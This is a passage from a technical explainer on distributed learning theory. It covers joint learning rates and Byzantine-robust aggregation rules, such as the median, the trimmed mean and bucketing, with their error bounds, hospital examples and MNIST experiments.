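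Randomising also matters for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues prove that, on some problems, a method that must return a single deterministic classifier from the class needs on the order of dn/ε² examples. With a convex loss, the nodes can use the average of the models from all rounds instead of picking one at random, because by Jensen's inequality its risk on every node is no higher than the average risk of those models. Zhang and colleagues extend their bound from classifiers to classes with bounded Rademacher complexity, which include linear predictors of bounded length.

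Joint learning can lose the fast 1/ε rate when labels are noisy. If some model makes no errors on any node, (d + n)/ε examples are enough. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) considers labels with a constant level of noise, for which a single distribution still needs only about d/ε examples. It shows that learning jointly needs on the order of n/ε² examples, even when each node can have a different classifier, because checking that a classifier is within ε of the best on a node takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. Learning each node separately avoids this check and takes about dn/ε examples. Ignoring constants, that is fewer than n/ε² once ε is below 1/d, or 0.05 for d = 20.

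## What happens when some nodes send wrong results?

The rates in the earlier sections assume that every node follows the procedure correctly. But a machine can crash, a hospital can code its outcomes the wrong way round, and someone can tamper with a phone. The standard model covers all these cases by letting faulty nodes send anything. The model also allows them to know the algorithm and everyone's data, and to coordinate. Faulty nodes are called Byzantine, and the others honest.

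A single faulty node can move a plain average anywhere. Suppose four honest hospitals report mean stays of 4.92, 4.98, 5.03 and 5.11 days, which average 5.01. If a fifth hospital reports 500, the average becomes 104. The fifth hospital can produce any average x by reporting 5x − 20.04. Adding honest nodes doesn't prevent this, because the faulty node can send a more extreme number. The same holds for averaged gradients in every round, so plain averaging reaches the 1/√(nm) rate only if all n nodes are honest.

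### Median and trimmed mean

The median takes the middle report instead of the average. The trimmed mean drops a share β of the reports at each end and averages the rest. With β = 1/5, it drops the highest and the lowest of the five:

| Report of the fifth hospital | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 104.0 | 5.03 | 5.04 |
| 5.15 | 5.04 | 5.03 | 5.04 |
| 0 | 4.01 | 4.98 | 4.98 |

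A report of 500 has the same effect on the median and the trimmed mean as a report of 5.15. The faulty hospital can still move the median anywhere between 4.98 and 5.03, but not outside that range. For a model with d parameters, the server applies the rule to each parameter separately, which gives the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean.

Yin and colleagues build these rules into gradient descent:

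1. The server sends the current model w to all nodes.
2. Each honest node returns the gradient of its local empirical risk at w. Faulty nodes return anything.
3. The server takes the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean of the n gradients.
4. It moves w a step of size 1/H against the result, where H bounds how fast the gradient of the population risk changes. If w leaves the set of allowed models, the server moves it back to the nearest one. Then the next round starts.

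Let Δ be the largest distance, over all allowed w, between the server's combined gradient and the true gradient ∇F(w). The maximum is over all w because the nodes reuse the same examples in every round. If the population risk has curvature λ, an exact gradient step multiplies the distance to the best model w⋆ by at most 1 − λ/(H + λ), and the error in the gradient adds at most Δ/H. After enough rounds, the distance is therefore at most about 2Δ/λ. Without curvature, about HB/Δ rounds reduce the excess risk to order BΔ, where B is the starting distance from w⋆.

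### The rate with a share α of faulty nodes

From here on, α is the share of faulty nodes, not a mixing weight. For the trimmed mean, Yin and colleagues prove that Δ is of order

α/√m + 1/√(nm) = (1/√m)·(α + 1/√n)

up to logarithms and the number of parameters, if β is a constant multiple of α.

The 1/√(nm) term is the usual sampling error. The 1/√m in the other term comes from the scatter of the honest nodes' gradients. Each honest gradient averages m examples, so in one coordinate it has a standard deviation of σ/√m, where σ² is the variance on a single example. A false report far outside this range has little effect, but one within it is hard to tell from an honest report. If all αn faulty nodes report high values, the median moves up to about the (50 + 50α)th percentile of the honest reports. When the honest reports are normally distributed, this is a shift of about 1.25α standard deviations,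 or 1.25ασ/√m.

With 100 nodes and 1,000 examples each, ten faulty nodes double the bound, because α then equals 1/√n = 0.1 and the two terms are equal. The table gives the rate for m = 1,000, without constants:

| Nodes | No faulty nodes | 1% faulty | 10% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0032 | 0.0035 | 0.0063 |
| 10,000 | 0.00032 | 0.00063 | 0.0035 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 0.00035 | 0.0032 |

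If a fixed share α of the nodes is faulty, the error can't fall below order α/√m, however many nodes join. With 10% faulty, cooperation reduces a single node's error of 0.032 by a factor of 10 at most. But if the number of faulty nodes stays fixed as honest ones join, the error from faulty nodes shrinks faster than the sampling error, so up to about √n faulty nodes leave the 1/√(nm) rate unchanged.

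These figures are distances between models. When the risk function is curved, the excess risk grows with the square of the distance. Ten faulty nodes in a hundred double the bound on the distance, so they quadruple the bound on the excess risk.

### No method can do better

Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for strongly convex losses, using the problem of estimating the mean of normal data when each node is faulty with probability α. On this problem, every method has an error of at least order α/√m + √(d/(nm)) with constant probability, however much the nodes communicate.

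The α/√m term arises because faulty nodes can make two different true means look identical. Suppose the true mean has one of two values that are 2.5ασ/√m apart. The distribution of an honest node's local mean is then nearly the same in both cases, differing only by a share of about α. Faulty nodes can send the reports that are missing in each case, so that the combined reports have the same distribution either way. No method can then tell the two cases apart, so any method must be off by at least 1.25ασ/√m in one of them. Faulty nodes can shift the median by the same amount. Sending raw records instead of summaries doesn't help, because a faulty node can invent records too.

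The two-coin problem extends this to losses without curvature. If the coins' biases are ½ ± 0.63α/√m, faulty nodes can hide the difference between the coins. For small α and large m, the expected excess risk on at least one of the two problems is then at least about 1.25αLB/√m, where L bounds the slope of the loss and B bounds the length of w.

### Choosing between the two rules

The median's bound has an extra term of order 1/m because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. Suppose lengths of stay follow an exponential distribution with mean 5 and each node holds 10 records. Half of the local means then lie below 4.83, so their median approaches 4.83 instead of 5 as nodes join, even if every node sends correct results. With 10,000 such nodes, this error of 0.17 is about ten times the sampling error of the plain average. The 1/m term is no larger than 1/√(nm) if m is at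 least n, the same condition that makes one-shot averaging safe.

The error bound for the trimmed mean has no 1/m term, but the server must know an upper limit β on the share of faulty nodes. The error bound depends on β instead of the actual share α, so with 100 nodes and β = 0.1 it is twice the usual 1/√(nm) even if no node is faulty. The proof also assumes that extreme gradients are rarer than they need to be in the proof for the median.

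Both guarantees weaken when the number of parameters, d, is large. The median theorem requires √(d·ln(nm)/n) to be below about ½. With 100 nodes, 1,000 examples each and the other constants equal to 1, this allows at most two parameters. The trimmed-mean theorem has no such condition, but its bound grows in proportion to d.

Two variants need less communication. In the first, each node trains to completion alone and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the finished models. Yin and colleagues prove the median's rate for this method only for quadratic losses. The second, from *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2021), is similar to DANE, except that only one node minimises its tilted risk and the median or trimmed mean of all nodes' gradients replaces their average. It reaches the same kind of rate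 for strongly convex problems, but the node that does the minimising must be honest.

Yin and colleagues tested their methods on MNIST, splitting its 60,000 training images of handwritten digits at random among the nodes. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

| Model and method | Faulty nodes | Average, all honest | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, gradient descent | 2 of 40 | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
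| Convolutional network, gradient descent | 1 of 10 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression, one round | 1 of 10 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | not tested |

The faulty nodes in these tests ran the algorithm correctly on wrong labels. In the gradient descent runs, they replaced each digit label y with 9 − y, and in the one-round runs they used random labels. Their messages were therefore moderate in size, but they still lowered the accuracy of the plain average by 8 to 17 percentage points. The tests don't show how the rules perform against the worst possible messages, and the trimmed mean had an advantage because it was set using the exact share of faulty nodes.

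### Honest nodes with unusual data

The α/√m term depends on honest nodes' reports agreeing more closely as m grows. If the nodes' data distributions differ, their reports stay apart however many examples they hold, and false reports are harder to tell from honest ones.

Suppose 90 hospitals report a mean stay of 5 days and ten report 8. If the ten are faulty, the honest average is 5. If the ten are honest rehabilitation hospitals and ten of the other 90 are faulty, the honest average is (80 × 5 + 10 × 8)/90 = 5.33. The reports are the same in both cases, so every method is off by at least a sixth of a day in one of them, however many records each hospital has.

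Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turn this ambiguity into a lower bound. Let ζ² bound the average squared distance of the honest nodes' gradients from their mean. With curvature λ, every method has an excess risk of at least order

αζ²/λ

on some problem, however long it trains. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same kind of construction, in which two problems with different minima give a robust rule the same result.

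In mean estimation, ζ is the spread τ of the node means, so the error can be of order √α·τ. With α = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, this is 0.032, the same as the error of one node with 1,000 examples and σ = 1. The factor is √α instead of α because a few honest nodes, like the rehabilitation hospitals, may have means very far from the rest. If the node means follow a normal distribution, the median shifts by only about 0.013.

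Robust rules can reduce accuracy even when every node is honest. If about half the nodes hold the value +1 and the rest −1, the mean is near 0, but the median of an odd number of nodes is +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues split an MNIST set with unequal class sizes among 20 honest nodes so that the nodes held different digits. The plain average reached 98.75% accuracy and the median reached 80.36%. When the same data was split at random, the median reached 97.72%.

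They also designed an attack that cannot be filtered out, in which faulty nodes copy one honest node. With 5 of 25 nodes faulty and data that differed between nodes, training reached 64.27% accuracy with the median and 92.73% with the plain average. The average did better because copied reports are never extreme, but other attacks can ruin it.

Their remedy, called bucketing, puts the nodes into random groups of two, averages each pair and applies the robust rule to the pair averages. This halves the variance between the reports, but it can double the share of reports that contain a faulty node's message. Bucketing raised the median's accuracy from 80.36% to 95.59% without faulty nodes, and from 64.27% to 78.60% under the copying attack. A rule that only limits how far each report can pull the result reached 98.78% without faulty nodes and 91.53% under the attack, even without bucketing,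 but its limit must suit the spread of the reports.

The lower bound doesn't apply if one model is best for every honest node. Their gradients then all approach zero near that model, so false reports stand out more as training goes on. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the minimum in this case if the honest nodes' gradients don't differ too much elsewhere. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, cover both situations by assuming that the average squared distance between the honest nodes' gradients and their mean is at most G² + B²‖∇F‖². Here F is the average risk of the honest nodes, and B is no longer a length. They prove matching upper and lower bounds, which include an error that training can't remove unless G = 0.

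### Does a faulty node widen the generalisation gap?

A faulty node can also make training more sensitive to single examples, which weakens the stability bounds on the gap. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that averages the n − f gradients that agree best, where f is the number of faulty nodes. It distinguishes nodes that may send arbitrary messages from nodes that follow the algorithm on poisoned data, meaning false examples fixed before training.

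With poisoned data, replacing one honest example changes the trained model's loss by at most

2ηL²T·[ f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m) ]

after T steps of size η on a smooth convex loss. Without faulty nodes, this is the earlier bound 2L²ηT/(nm). With 10 faulty nodes out of 100, the term f/(n − f) is 0.11 and the other is 0.00001.

The new term appears because one example can change which nodes the server drops. Suppose three nodes have gradients 0, −1 and 0.99, and the server averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99. If changing one example moves the first gradient to −0.02, the closest pair becomes −0.02 and −1, and the model moves in the opposite direction. Boudou and colleagues prove that the bound is tight up to a constant.

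Arbitrary messages are worse than poisoned data, because faulty nodes can watch the exchange and change their behaviour when one example changes. If f of the n nodes are faulty and f is at least n/3, the extra term is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)). With 40 faulty nodes out of 100, this expression is 1.41, compared with 0.67 for poisoned data. Below a third, it is not known whether the difference is more than a constant factor. In a numerical test with 15 nodes, arbitrary messages produced the larger gap for every f from 1 to 7.

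The gap can be much smaller than the sensitivity. In the example that Boudou and colleagues use to link the two, with one example per node, the gap is only 1/(4(n − f)) of the sensitivity. For linear predictors, if the server keeps the weights within length B, uniform convergence limits the average gap on the honest nodes' data to 2LB/√((n − f)m), whichever model the faulty nodes steer towards. With 90 honest hospitals and L = B = 1, that is 0.0067. The lasting damage in such problems is optimisation error, because the faulty nodes steer training to a model that fits the honest data badly.

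*Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* gives a more pessimistic bound on the gap, with a term that doesn't shrink with more data and grows with heterogeneity and gradient noise. The paper infers that honest nodes with identical distributions and plenty of data need not cooperate when some nodes are faulty. But this inference comes from comparing upper bounds, and the nodes in the paper's algorithm use gradients from single examples, whose noise doesn't shrink as m grows. If nodes send full gradients instead, the rate (1/√m)(α + 1/√n) is below a single node's 1/√m, apart from constants and the number of parameters, as long as α is well below ½. If full gradients take too much computation, nodes can send a running average of their recent gradients, called momentum. Ruan and colleagues prove that this removes the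 lasting error due to gradient noise.
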